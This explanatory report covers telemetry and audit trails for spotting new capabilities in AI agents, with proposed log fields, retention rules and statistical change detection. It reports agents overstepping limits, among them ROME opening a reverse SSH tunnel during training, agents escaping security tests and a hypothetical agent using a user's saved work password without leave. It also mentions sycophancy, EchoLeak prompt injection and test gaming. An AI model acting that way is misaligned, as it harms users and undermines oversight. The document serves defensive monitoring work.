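# Telemetry and audit trails for detecting new AI capabilities: what a minimum monitoring regime would record

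## What are telemetry and audit trails, and why use them to look for new capabilities?

Telemetry is data that a system automatically sends out about what it is doing. An audit trail is a set of records that lets others establish later who or what took each action, when, and under whose authority. Engineers and auditors have long used both. In recent years, researchers and companies have proposed extending them to AI agents, which are AI models that run in a loop with tools, such as a browser or a payment service, so they can take many steps towards a goal. One purpose is to determine who is responsible after something goes wrong. Another is to notice abilities and habits that nobody had tested the agent for.

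*Let It Flow* (2025) describes such a case from the training of ROME, an agent model for programming work. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the training servers, including attempts to probe the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. ROME's engineers first suspected a badly configured network or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular times. They then compared the firewall's timestamps with their system telemetry and training traces. The odd traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and executing code, and the model's logs for those episodes contained the steps that had produced it. The prompts contained no request for any of this. In one instance the agent had opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection made from inside a protected network that gives an outside machine a way back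 in.

The engineers needed two records to find the cause of the problem. The training curves, which plot a model's progress, showed no sign of it. The firewall log showed that something was wrong but not what was causing it. The model logs contained the cause, but the engineers needed the firewall log to know where to look, and the clocks for the two records had to agree closely enough for them to match entries.

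### The terms, in one booking

Suppose Ana asks an agent to book a flight from Lisbon to Oslo on Thursday for under €300. The harness, the software around the model, builds the model's input, runs its tool calls and stores its memory. A tool call is a request by the model that the harness carries out, in this case a search, a page visit or a payment. A run is everything from Ana's request to the ticket.

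| Term | Meaning | In Ana's booking |
|---|---|---|
| Telemetry | Data that the system sends out automatically about what it is doing | 14 model calls, 9 web requests, one time-out |
| Log | A list of entries in order of time, one for each event | 10:42:07, payment tool, €284, success |
| Trace | Linked records of the steps of one run, showing which step caused which | The time-out at one airline led to a search at another, and that search to the purchase |
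| Transcript | The full text of a run: inputs, outputs, tool calls, results and, where kept, reasoning | Ana's request, the fare pages as the model received them, its remarks before choosing |
| Audit trail | Records kept so that someone else can later establish who or what did which thing, when and under whose authority | Ana's approval of the payment, the identity of the agent, the spending limit in force |

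In practice the terms overlap. TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, a guide for corporate security chiefs, uses "AI audit logs" for records of every interaction and every change to the system, which covers most of the table. The guide also requires that nobody can alter an entry afterwards. That requirement reflects how audit trails differ from telemetry, since a record's purpose makes it an audit trail, whatever it contains. A complete transcript may still be useless to Ana in disputing the charge if the vendor can rewrite it without being detected.

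People can use such data while the agent is working or after it has finished. In live monitoring, software examines each step as it happens and may stop it, for instance by holding any payment above €300 until Ana confirms. In reconstruction, somebody later works back from a result to its causes. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, compare the two with a messaging app, where a moderation filter can delete a harmful message immediately without anyone keeping the chat. Live monitoring therefore needs no archive, which suits customers who do not want the provider to store their data. But the filter has to decide immediately, so it catches only what its makers know how to recognise that quickly, such as a broken rule, an exceeded cap or perhaps a statistical oddity. With a stored record, people can later search for something nobody had thought of when the agent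 acted.

### Three different discoveries

"New behaviour" can mean a new capability, a change in tendency or an action outside the permitted task. Investigators need different evidence for each.

A capability is what a system can do with given tools, settings and computing budget, whether or not it usually does it. Suppose Ana's agent finds that an airline sells seats only by telephone, writes a small program to place the call over the internet, and gets a valid ticket. That one run shows that this model can do this with these tools, provided the record includes the tools, the budget, any human help, and confirmation from the airline, since the agent's own claim of success is not enough. To call the ability new, an investigator also needs records of earlier failed attempts. Months without an example are only weak evidence that the ability is new, because the agent may never have had a reason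 to try.

A change in tendency, or behaviour change, is a shift in what a system tends to do, with or without a new capability. Suppose the agent could always buy "hidden-city" tickets, where a traveller books a longer journey and gets off at the stopover to save money. It does so in 2 of 1,000 bookings in March and 40 of 1,000 in April. No single transcript shows the shift, so an analyst needs the counts, the totals, and a baseline (a measurement of normal behaviour to compare later behaviour against). The analyst must also rule out that the increase came from April's customers asking for cheaper fares.

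An agent can act outside its permitted task without gaining a new ability or doing so often. For example, the agent finds Ana's work password in her browser and logs in to her employer's travel portal to get the corporate discount. It has always been able to log in to websites, and it may do this only once in a million runs. A single record of the log-in is enough to show that the agent went beyond its task, but only if there is also a record of what Ana had allowed, because the log-in would be fine if she had asked for it.

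By this classification, the ROME case is good evidence that a model acted outside its task, because the engineers could compare the prompts, tool calls and traffic. It also shows that the model could open a tunnel with the tools it had, though matching timestamps cannot show whether an earlier version could have done the same. The engineers attribute the behaviour to reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, and call it an "instrumental side effect" of tool use under that training. This is a claim about the model's tendencies, and it would be better supported by knowing how often earlier saved versions did such things when given the same tasks and tools.

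### What tests before release leave out

Developers test models before release, but each test covers only one combination of model, harness, tools, tasks, and limit on time or money. Users later run other combinations. Ten optional tools allow 1,024 different tool sets, and with three harnesses and three budgets there are 9,216 combinations, without counting different tasks.

According to Chan and colleagues, users and companies may change a model after release by fine-tuning it (training it further), connecting it to new tools, or adding scaffolding, which is the prompts, memory and planning steps through which a harness helps a model pursue a goal. Only fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers inside it that are set by training. If the travel agent is given a memory that lasts between sessions, its weights stay the same, but it can now watch a fare for three weeks and buy at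 the lowest point, which it could not have done in a ten-minute test.

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) also argue, in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, that adding tools can unpredictably expand what a system can do. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* makes a stronger claim, that in recent evaluations several smaller models connected by a good harness have often outperformed larger frontier models. It advocates open models, so its "often" may overstate how common this is. But the effect it describes is the one that worries testers, because the gain comes from how the models are connected.

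Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that the share of "action" tools, which agents use to edit files, run code or carry out financial transactions, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. A developer would learn little about this newer mix of tools from tests built around agents that mostly search and read.

Deployment also produces many more runs than testing, so rare behavior is more likely to appear. If an agent does something dangerous once in 10,000 runs, a test of 500 runs has about a 5% chance of catching it (1 − 0.9999^500 ≈ 0.049), while a million runs by customers would contain about a hundred instances. A run of a thousand steps also has more chances for a rare step to occur than a run of twenty.

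ROME misbehaved during training, before any release test could have helped. Chan and colleagues count an agent as deployed even if only its developer uses it, and the case for keeping records seems to extend to training.

### Where the proposal comes from

Chan and colleagues gave the proposal its present outline. They define visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used, and they assess three kinds of measure for providing it. Agent identifiers show that an agent took an action, and possibly which agent. For example, the airline's server might receive, along with Ana's booking, a short header naming the agent and the company that runs it. Real-time monitoring is the live checking described above. Activity logs are stored records of certain inputs and outputs. The company that runs the agent, which they call the deployer, can by default see all the agent's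 inputs and outputs, while the airline sees only its own part of the exchange. An identifier lets the airline tell the deployer which agent's run to look up.

The paper by Chan and colleagues is conceptual and mostly about accountability, meaning tying a harm to a user, developer or deployer. They mention only briefly that people might find unforeseen behaviour in logs, as a way to improve live monitoring. They asked for more work on feasibility and on the harm such measures could do, above all to privacy, rather than advocating immediate adoption. A year later one of them, Kolt, was more doubtful about traditional supervision. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), he warns that monitoring, a standard remedy when people delegate work, might not be effective for agents that make uninterpretable decisions at superhuman speed and scale. He still includes visibility among the principles that new technical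 and legal infrastructure should support.

Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed that robots and autonomous systems should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, so that investigators could discover how and why a robot had caused an accident. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) followed with a draft standard in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*. They report that flight data recorders were introduced for larger aircraft in 1958 and at first recorded little more than navigation data and the pilots' movement of the controls, while those on modern aircraft record more than 1,000 parameters. The draft standard makes the robot's recorder passive, meaning that data flows only from robot to recorder and the recorder must not affect the robot's operation. When its storage is full, the recorder overwrites the oldest entry with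 the newest.

In August 2026, Nvidia vice president Justin Boitano said an AI agent's harness "is the flight recorder" because it has visibility into everything the agent does, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). He was explaining a draft scheme from an alliance of more than 120 organisations. Under the scheme, members would preserve prompts, traces, tool calls and permissions after incidents like those of that summer, when agents escaped from security tests.

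The comparison is useful but fails in two ways. First, unlike a passive recorder, a harness carries out the tool calls it records, and an agent with enough access to the machine might be able to reach the records too. Second, a recorder that keeps only the recent past suits a crash investigation, but an analyst who suspects a slow change in tendency needs records from months earlier, which the recorder may have overwritten.

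### A minimal control, and the objection to it

Logging is a minimal measure because it blocks nothing and assumes very little. The agent's actions still go through, but people can find out about them. To write a filter, someone has to say in advance what a forbidden action looks like, and to design a test, someone has to think of a task that would bring out the behaviour. Logging needs only a place that the agent's actions pass through, and the harness already provides one. Chan and colleagues point out that common frameworks for building agents already log certain actions. Somebody must still choose what to record and for how long, and pay for it, but logging is attractive for detecting unfamiliar capabilities because nobody has to have imagined the behaviour beforehand.

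But records are useful for detection only if someone reads them. Investigators had long used flight data to explain crashes, yet GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1997), a report from the audit office of the US Congress, describes it as a recent development that some American airlines were analysing data from uneventful flights to correct problems before they led to accidents. This was almost forty years after the first recorders. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, later said such programmes were meant to correct "adverse safety trends before they can lead to accidents" and to check afterwards whether the correction had worked. Stein and colleagues similarly conclude that monitoring in medicine and transport has been at least partly effective, and more so where it was tied to follow-up.

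Agents also produce more activity records than people can read. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, involved roughly 17,600 agent actions over five days, according to Brian Kuan, the developer of a logging tool, in Help Net Security's *Halo-record* (2026). At one action a minute, reading them all would take twelve days around the clock. Software can do the first pass, but somebody must then review what it flags. Srikumar and Nguyen point to corporate security teams, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71% report burnout.

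The objection applies to detection, but much less to reconstruction. ROME's engineers learned of the tunnel only after the firewall raised an alarm, but without the logs they would have had no explanation for it and might have kept looking for an intruder. Rules about network traffic triggered the alarm, not a person reviewing what the agent did. If the agent had done something equally unwelcome through a connection the firewall allowed, the logs could have recorded every step, but the engineers would have had no reason to open them.

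## What must the minimum record contain?

A record is useful only if investigators can use it to answer their questions later. If Ana disputes a charge, or an analyst suspects that her travel agent can do something new, they need to know much the same things: which system acted, in what configuration, on whose authority, with what input, through which tool, with what result, and how much time and computing it used. The table lists these as fields, grouped by the layer where software can collect them.

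| Layer | Question | Fields |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Which system acted? | Provider, exact model that answered, version of the agent software |
| System prompt, tools and permissions | In what configuration? | Prompt version, list of available tools, limits in force, computing budget |
| Identity and delegation | On whose authority? | Agent, user (under a pseudonym), parent run, authority passed on |
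| Model calls | With what input? | Complete input, output, tokens (the word-pieces that models process), duration |
| Tool calls | Through which tool, with what result? | Tool and version, parameters, result, errors and refusals |
| Memory and context | With what input from earlier? | Notes that the agent reads, writes or deletes; text that the harness cuts or shortens |
| Network connections | Through which tool, and to where? | Time, program, destination, amount of data |
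| Human approvals | On whose authority? | What the person saw, the decision, the time |
| Outcome | With what result, at what cost? | Confirmation from outside the agent; total time, tokens and money |

Each entry also needs a timestamp, its own ID, the ID of the run, and the ID of the step that caused it. Investigators need these to put the entries in order and match them with records from another machine, as ROME's engineers did with the firewall log.

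### What goes unseen without each field

The model name in a request may not identify the exact model that answers. For example, a request for "gpt-4" may be answered by "gpt-4-0613". OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a shared vocabulary for telemetry from an open-source project, has separate fields for the model requested and the model that responded. If Ana's vendor logs only the requested name and the provider points that name at a newer model, any change that follows will look as if it came from the customers. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft logging format for AI agents, requires the version of the agent software but makes the model name optional, so a vendor could follow the draft and still have no record of the switch.

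A version number shows when a system changed but not why. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o overly flattering. OpenAI suspected the cause was a combination of training changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. To help explain such cases, Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep a change log for every new version, covering training data, learning methods and the harness.

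A developer can change a model's behaviour without any training by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions added to every conversation. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up an alleged genocide of white South Africans in unrelated conversations, and xAI attributed this to a modification of the system prompt. An investigator who had the model version but not the prompt version would have looked for the cause in the model instead of the prompt.

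The record must also include the agent's available tools and computing budget, because a change in either can look like a new capability. If the vendor adds a telephone tool on Monday and agents start buying seats by telephone on Tuesday, an analyst without the tool list would wrongly credit the model with the change. Ezell and colleagues note that agents also do better with more computing, for instance by trying a task repeatedly. An agent that solves a problem on its fiftieth attempt may have had the same chance of success per attempt six months earlier, when its budget allowed only five attempts.

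Permissions show whether an action went beyond the task, but logs often lack them. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies of agent logs. They found that existing methods commonly keep inputs, outputs and timings, while fewer keep the permissions that governed an action or the reasoning behind it. They attribute the difference to what software can observe directly. For example, a program can detect a log-in, but somebody has to add the record of who allowed it.

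The methods that Wang and colleagues reviewed also record links between agents inconsistently. Suppose Ana's agent starts ten helper agents, and each asks the airline to hold a seat. Each helper's log looks like an ordinary enquiry, and only the link to the parent run shows that one agent is holding ten seats for one passenger. Sharif requires an agent that splits its work into parallel paths to give each path its own session identifier and to note that identifier in the parent's record. Without such links, an analyst could not see that agents had begun to divide work among copies of themselves.

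For model calls, the important field is the complete input as the harness assembled it, which is usually much longer than what the user typed. In EchoLeak, a vulnerability researchers demonstrated in 2025, hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, disclose confidential data. If a log held only the user's words and Copilot's answers, the leak would seem unprompted. If the log also included the email, an investigator could see that Copilot was following a stranger's instructions rather than showing a new tendency to leak data. Ezell and colleagues point out that the public advisories on EchoLeak lack this material, so outsiders cannot establish why Copilot complied or whether Microsoft's fix is adequate.

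The record needs each tool call's parameters and results because a tool's name may reveal little about what the agent did with it. A shell, for example, runs whatever command the agent gives it, so the entry "shell, success" would be the same whether the agent harmlessly listed files or opened a tunnel, as ROME did. The record also needs errors. Ezell and colleagues imagine a customer-service agent that looks up each customer's orders but falls back on generic advice whenever the order system limits its requests. A reviewer who saw only the advice might mistake the effect of the request limit for a change in the agent's tendencies.

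The record should also include refusals, because in a log of only the actions that went through, an agent that tries a forbidden payment once a month looks the same as one that tries it every hour. Sharif's format has separate outcomes for "denied" and "escalated" (passed to a human), and requires an entry for either decision before any action takes place. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, the draft also requires an entry before and after every action that changes something outside the agent. If the machine crashes halfway through an action, the first entry still shows what the agent was about to do.

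An agent's memory lets one run affect later ones. Suppose the travel agent writes itself a note in March that a certain airline never checks the expiry date of discount codes, and in April starts using expired codes. The April transcripts will show the codes but not where the idea came from, unless the harness logged the note both when the agent wrote it and when it read it. The harness may also remove information by replacing the early part of a conversation with a summary when the conversation becomes too long. If the summary omits the €300 limit, the agent will seem to have started ignoring limits. Published formats barely cover memory. Sharif's list of action types has no type for it, and Microsoft's *Observability for Generative AI and agentic AI systems*, a guide for companies that run agents, mentions it only among possible additions to the OpenTelemetry vocabulary.

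Network records cover what happens after a tool call starts a program. The harness logs one command, but the program may then open a hundred connections that don't pass through the harness. Recording those connections requires a separate monitor, such as a firewall, a gateway or a probe in the operating system. Wang and colleagues describe AgentSight, a tool that monitors an agent's model traffic and its effects on the machine from outside the agent's software. They found that few methods combine such external records with the agent's internal ones. Whoever combines them must work out which step of which agent caused each external event.

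The record must include human approvals because people can hide a change in the agent by correcting it. If Ana rejects every hidden-city ticket, the bookings look the same whether the agent proposes one a year or one a day. Sharif's optional entry for a human intervention therefore includes the action the agent would otherwise have taken. Approvals can also make an unchanged agent appear to have changed. If customers begin to click "always allow", the agent completes more risky actions even though it proposes no more than before.

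The outcome field should hold outside confirmation, such as the airline's. The record should also include the time taken and tokens used, because a change in effort may be the first sign of a change in method. If a programming agent that usually works for forty minutes starts finishing in two, it may have improved, or it may have found a way to pass the tests without doing the work. OWASP's *C13 監視、ログ記録、異常検出 (Monitoring, Logging & Anomaly Detection)*, a chapter in a security non-profit's standard for checking AI systems, includes a check that operators detect abnormal ratios of output to input tokens.

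### Training runs, tests and unreleased models

ROME opened its tunnel during training, and the agent escapes that prompted the industry's draft scheme in the summer of 2026 happened during security tests. A regime that began recording at release would have missed these incidents.

Tests also supply the earlier attempts needed to judge whether an ability is new. Suppose the travel agent buys a seat by telephone in October, and the developer has kept only its August test scores. The developer knows that the August version failed a telephone task, but not whether it dialled the wrong number, never tried, or had no telephone tool. Each possibility leads to a different conclusion about what changed. If the August record has the same fields as the October record, an analyst can check whether the model, tools and budget matched before comparing the results.

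Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose an audit trail that starts before release. It uses shared identifiers to link training data, saved versions of a model, evaluations and deployments, so an investigator can trace a product back to the run that produced it. It also gives human decisions the same standing as technical events. When a manager approves a release or waives a control, the entry contains the owner, the reason, the scope and any conditions. The paper presents a small software library built to show that developers can add such records to a common training program with a few lines of code.

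The library's training events include the start of a run, the end of a pass through the data, an evaluation and a saved checkpoint. An investigator could use them to identify which version of ROME was in training when the firewall raised its alarm, but not to find the tunnel, which the agent opened in one of many practice episodes between two checkpoints. When an agent trains by using real tools, its developer therefore needs to record each step the agent takes, as it would for a product, in addition to the model's history.

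The same argument applies, perhaps more strongly, to unreleased models that a developer's staff already use. Nobody has a baseline for such a model yet, and staff may give it access to internal code and machines that no customer's agent could reach. Privacy is an important objection to keeping customers' text, but it matters less in training and testing, where most tasks are artificial.

### Where published specifications disagree

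Several published documents could serve as a starting point for a minimum record, though none is a finished standard written for this purpose.

| Document | Status in October 2026 | What it asks for | Text of prompts and results | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ezell and colleagues | Research recommendations from 2025, binding on nobody | Inputs and outputs of every component, change logs, tool versions and states | Full text by default | A default period, longer for riskier uses |
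| Microsoft | Company guidance, linked to its own products | Identity, run identifiers, retrieval sources, tool names, arguments, permissions and outputs | Yes, within limits that each company sets | No figure |
| OpenTelemetry | "Development", the project's label for conventions that are not yet stable | Operation and provider; model, agent version and conversation where available | Off unless the operator switches it on | No figure |
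| OWASP | Verification standard, with its logging chapter still changing | Time, user, session, model version, token count, hash of the input, prompt version, filter result | Only after a security event, or with consent and a legal basis | An "appropriate" policy |
| Sharif | Individual draft, due to expire on 19 February 2027 | Twelve fields, including agent version, action, outcome and links to the previous entry | Hashes only; raw text in a separate store | 6 months, or 12 for high-risk systems |

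Two of these are less settled than their format suggests. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a post on a software vendor's blog, reports that OpenTelemetry moved its generative AI vocabulary to a separate repository in June and had made no official release there by 21 August. OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, a notice on the old page, confirms the move. A company that adopts the field names now should expect some to change. Sharif's text is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the IETF, the body behind many internet standards. Internet-Drafts expire after six months at most and, according to their standard wording, should be cited only as work in progress.

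The sharpest disagreement is over whether to store full text by default. Ezell and colleagues want developers and deployers to store complete inputs and outputs, while OWASP wants metadata for every interaction and full text only in exceptional cases. OpenTelemetry leaves the choice to the operator, but its text fields are off by default.

The two sources differ partly because their purposes differ. Ezell and colleagues want to explain incidents, which usually requires knowing what the agent read and wrote. OWASP's chapter is about security, and a store of every customer's conversations is a target for thieves. But an exception that keeps text only when ready-made rules flag something does little to capture unfamiliar behaviour. When Ana's agent finds a real password and logs in correctly, a filter for known attacks may have nothing to flag, and the operator would then keep no text from the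 run an investigator would most want to read.

Sharif's position is easier to reconcile with keeping full text. The draft bans raw inputs and outputs from the audit trail and replaces them with hashes. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing even one letter gives a different one. Operators may keep the raw text in a separate system with its own access controls, linked to the trail by each record's identifier. An investigator can then read the text there and use the hash in the trail to check that it matches what the agent handled at the time.

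The documents also differ over what identifies a system. OpenTelemetry requires the provider's name for a call to an agent, but notes that this may differ from the model's actual provider. OWASP requires the model, and its basic list includes the system prompt version, which would have been enough to date the change in Grok. Of the five, Microsoft most plainly asks operators to log the permissions attached to each tool call. Sharif instead records a "trust level" from L0 to L4, which grades how well others have verified the agent's identity. This helps a bank decide whether to accept a payment, but an agent at the highest level can still do something its user never allowed.

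For detecting new capabilities, the best combination seems to be OWASP's configuration fields, Microsoft's record of permissions, Sharif's logging of refusals and of entries written before each action, and full text kept for at least a while, as Ezell and colleagues propose. Records of memory and network connections would have to come from other sources.

### One run, recorded twice

Suppose Ana types: "Please book me a flight from Lisbon to Oslo on Thursday for under 300 euros." The harness writes an opening record with the agent's version, the exact model, version 14 of the system prompt, three tools (fare search, browser and payment), a limit of €300 and a pseudonym for Ana. The agent then takes five steps. With metadata only, the log looks like this:

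| Step | Time | Tool and action | Destination | Tokens in / out | Seconds | Status | Hash of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15:03:12 | Fare search | Fare website | 1,850 / 95 | 2.4 | Success | 7c1e… |
| 2 | 15:03:20 | Browser, read | Ana's computer | 2,600 / 60 | 0.3 | Success | b904… |
| 3 | 15:03:27 | Browser, submit form | Employer's travel portal | 2,750 / 80 | 1.9 | Success | 19fa… |
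| 4 | 15:03:41 | Browser, read page | Employer's travel portal | 4,900 / 110 | 2.2 | Success | e35d… |
| 5 | 15:04:07 | Payment | Card processor | 5,300 / 70 | 3.0 | Success | 02b8… |

If the operator also keeps the content, each step gains two more fields. The harness masks the password before storing it.

| Step | Input to the tool | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lisbon to Oslo, Thursday, one adult | Six fares, the lowest €341 |
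| 2 | Open the saved log-ins and search for "travel" | One entry: Ana's work account, with a password |
| 3 | Log in to the portal as Ana | "Welcome, Ana" |
| 4 | The same route at the company rate | One fare, €271 |
| 5 | Pay €271 with Ana's own card | Booking reference; the airline confirms the ticket |

The two versions differ in which questions an investigator can answer:

| Question | Metadata only | With content |
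|---|---|---|
| Which model, prompt version and tools did the run use? | Answered by the opening record | The same |
| Did the agent contact the employer's portal? | Yes, in steps 3 and 4 | Yes |
| Did it stay under €300? | Unknown | Yes, it paid €271 |
| Where did it get the password? | Perhaps in step 2 | From the log-ins saved in the browser |
| Had Ana told it to use her work account? | Unknown | No |
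| How many runs this month contacted an employer's portal? | A count across all runs gives the answer | The same count |
| Why did it choose the portal? | Unknown | The high fares suggest a reason; any stored reasoning text may say more |
| Is the ability new? | Unknown from one run | Unknown from one run |

The five rows of metadata could look almost identical whether the agent used Ana's work account with her permission or without it. She might have asked only for a cheap flight, or she might have added "Use my work account if that is cheaper". An investigator who had only metadata could find every run of this kind and still not know whether any of them was a problem.

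Hashes help only a little here because nobody can recover the request from its hash. If Ana still has a copy of her request, an investigator can compute its hash and compare it with the stored one. For applications built on its cloud service, Microsoft suggests logging a hash of the prompt together with its first 80 characters, after removing sensitive details. Ana's sentence is 76 characters long, so the sample would omit almost anything she wrote after it, including any permission to use the work account.

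The metadata is still useful. Without the destination column, steps 3 and 4 would look like ordinary page visits and the run would not stand out. The metadata is also enough to count how often agents do such things across many runs, without reading what Ana wrote. Reviewers can use metadata to find the runs that deserve attention, then read the content to judge them.

### What to keep, and for how long

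Operators should always keep the opening record of each run and the single line for each step: times, identifiers, tool, destination, status, tokens, duration and hashes. They should also keep approvals, refusals, configuration changes and the confirmed outcome. These entries are small, and a baseline may require many months of them. Keeping them for Sharif's six or twelve months would cover the comparison of March with April in the hidden-city example, but not a slow drift over two years. Operators should also keep the full text of every version of the system prompt and tool definitions. One stored copy of each version is enough for all the runs that used it, and a version number is of little use without the text it refers to.

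The record should keep content for a limited time. Content includes complete inputs and outputs, tool parameters and results, changes to memory and, where available, reasoning text. The retention period should be longer than the usual detection lag, the time between when a behaviour first occurs and when someone able to act recognises it. If the provider deletes text after 30 days and an analyst notices the rise in hidden-city tickets after six weeks, the earliest examples are gone. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept content for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its rules. Ezell and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement, with longer periods where harm is more likely or more serious, for example when agents help with financial decisions, can buy things through a user's accounts, or handle material about weapons. Some approved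 customers have agreements under which the provider stores nothing by default. Ezell and colleagues accept that this may make a full investigation impossible, and suggest limiting who qualifies.

Other material is too bulky or intrusive to collect without a specific reason: a copy of the machine's disk, the full network traffic, the state of each tool before and after the agent used it, and whatever is needed to rerun the episode. Possible triggers for collecting this material include a firewall alert, a customer's complaint, an attempt to exceed a permission or a sudden jump in cost. Ezell and colleagues list the same model version, settings and software environment as requirements for a rerun. An operator who rents a model from another company cannot store the model, so the provider would have to preserve it.

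Recording that starts only when a trigger fires misses what happened earlier in the run. If an alert goes off when Ana's agent logs in at step 3, for example, the record will lack the search for her password at step 2. A trigger should therefore first stop the deletion of content already in the limited-time store, for that run and for similar ones. Operators should also exempt a small random sample of ordinary runs from deletion, because behaviour nobody anticipated may not set off a trigger.

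## How do measurements over time show that a system has changed?

A stored run shows what an agent did once. To find out whether the agent has changed, someone has to measure the same thing at different times, then rule out chance and causes outside the agent. These comparisons can come from active measurement, in which testers give every version and configuration the same fixed set of tasks, and from passive measurement, in which analysts track quantities in the records of ordinary use.

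### Fixed tests and ordinary use

Suppose Ana's vendor keeps 200 booking tasks on simulated airline websites, each with a check that the ticket is valid. It reruns them whenever it changes the model, the system prompt, the tools or the computing budget. No customers take part, so changes in their behavior cannot affect the score. The vendor should include tasks that the agent has never completed, since a new capability would show up there first. It also has to keep the tasks out of the training data, or a later model may score better only because it has seen the answers. But a fixed set cannot show an ability that none of its tasks requires, such as buying a seat by telephone.

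Ordinary use covers tasks that no tester thought of, but every quantity an analyst can follow there has more than one possible explanation:

| Quantity | A rise may mean that | It may also mean that |
|---|---|---|
| Length of unassisted work | The agent can handle longer tasks alone | Users interrupt less, or the servers are slower |
| Success by task difficulty | The agent solves harder tasks | The tasks labelled "hard" have become easier |
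| First uses of a tool or tool sequence | The agent has found a new method | The vendor has just added the tool |
| Refused permissions per 1,000 runs | The agent attempts more forbidden actions | The vendor has tightened the rules |
| Computing used per task | The agent searches longer or retries more | The vendor has raised the budget |

Analysts need to filter first uses because most are harmless. An agent with 20 tools has 8,000 possible sequences of three calls, so new sequences turn up all the time. An analyst might review only those that use a saved password or make a payment.

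Tracking results alone is also risky. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives the example of an agent that steadily approves 73% of credit applications while its reasons shift. A test on the approval rate would not detect this shift. The paper proposes also tracking the agent's written reasoning, but only as a proxy, because stable written reasoning does not prove that the hidden reasoning is unchanged.

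### How large a difference counts?

Suppose the old version of the travel agent solves 80 of the 200 tasks (40%) and the new one solves 100 (50%). Both scores are partly luck, because an agent may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. The two-proportion test compares the difference with the standard error, the typical size of a difference that luck alone would produce. If the versions were equally good, the best estimate of their common success rate would be 180 out of 400, or 45%, which gives:

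standard error = √(0.45 × 0.55 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.0497, or about 5 points

z = (0.50 − 0.40) / 0.0497 ≈ 2.01

By convention, a difference counts as detected if z is above 1.96, because two equally good versions would differ by that much, in either direction, in only 5% of comparisons. The rise from 40% to 50% barely meets this threshold. If the new version had solved 99 tasks instead of 100, z would have been 1.91 and the vendor could not have claimed a change. The 95% confidence interval for the rise is about 0.3 to 19.7 points, so the vendor knows very little about how large the rise is.

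Small test sets also miss real changes. If the new version is truly 10 points better, a test with 200 tasks per version will detect the improvement only about half the time. To detect it four times out of five, the vendor needs about 390 tasks per version, or about 1,530 if the true improvement is 5 points.

The vendor can learn more from the same 200 tasks if it records the result of each task and not only the total. Suppose the new version solves 30 tasks that the old one failed, and fails 10 that the old one solved. The other 160 tasks give no evidence about which version is better, so McNemar's test uses only the 40 that changed. It gives z = (30 − 10) / √40 ≈ 3.2, which is much stronger evidence than the totals alone provide. If 60 tasks had changed one way and 40 the other, the totals would still differ by 20, but z would be only 2.0.

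Testing many measures makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent measures and a 5% error rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, if nothing has changed. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of measures, so each is tested at 0.25%. That requires a z-score of about 3.02, or a rise of about 15 percentage points on 200 tasks per version. The rise from 40% to 50% no longer meets the threshold, because a difference at least that large would occur by chance in 4.4% of comparisons.

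The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. For each measure, an analyst calculates the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large (the p-value), then sorts these values from smallest to largest. With 20 measures, the smallest must be below 1/20 of 5%, the second below 2/20 of 5%, and so on. The analyst accepts the last change in the list that meets its limit and all those before it. This limits the expected share of false alarms among the accepted changes to 5%. The procedure suits a vendor deciding which changes to investigate, since a wasted investigation does little harm, while Bonferroni is better for deciding whether to withdraw a product.

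A vendor that checks 20 measures every day runs 7,300 tests a year and, at the 5% level, should expect about 365 false alarms. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) points out that monitoring each agent separately, which might identify the agent responsible for a shift, also increases the number of tests.

### Finding a change of unknown date

The two-proportion test suits a change whose date the vendor knows, such as a release. In ordinary use, it may be unclear whether or when a change happened. Change-point detection handles this case by following a series of measurements and raising an alarm when they stop fitting the baseline. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the aim as limiting false alarms while detecting real changes as quickly as possible.

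A classic method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. Suppose the travel agent makes 1,000 runs a day, of which 20 on average include a refused payment, and the vendor wants to notice a rise to 25. Each day the vendor subtracts 22.5, the midpoint, from that day's count of runs with a refused payment and adds the result to a running sum. If the sum would fall below zero, the vendor sets it to zero. The alarm goes off when the sum passes 22.

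| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused payments | 19 | 22 | 26 | 24 | 28 | 25 | 27 | 23 | 26 | 29 |
| Running sum | 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 5 | 10.5 | 13 | 17.5 | 18 | 21.5 | 28 |

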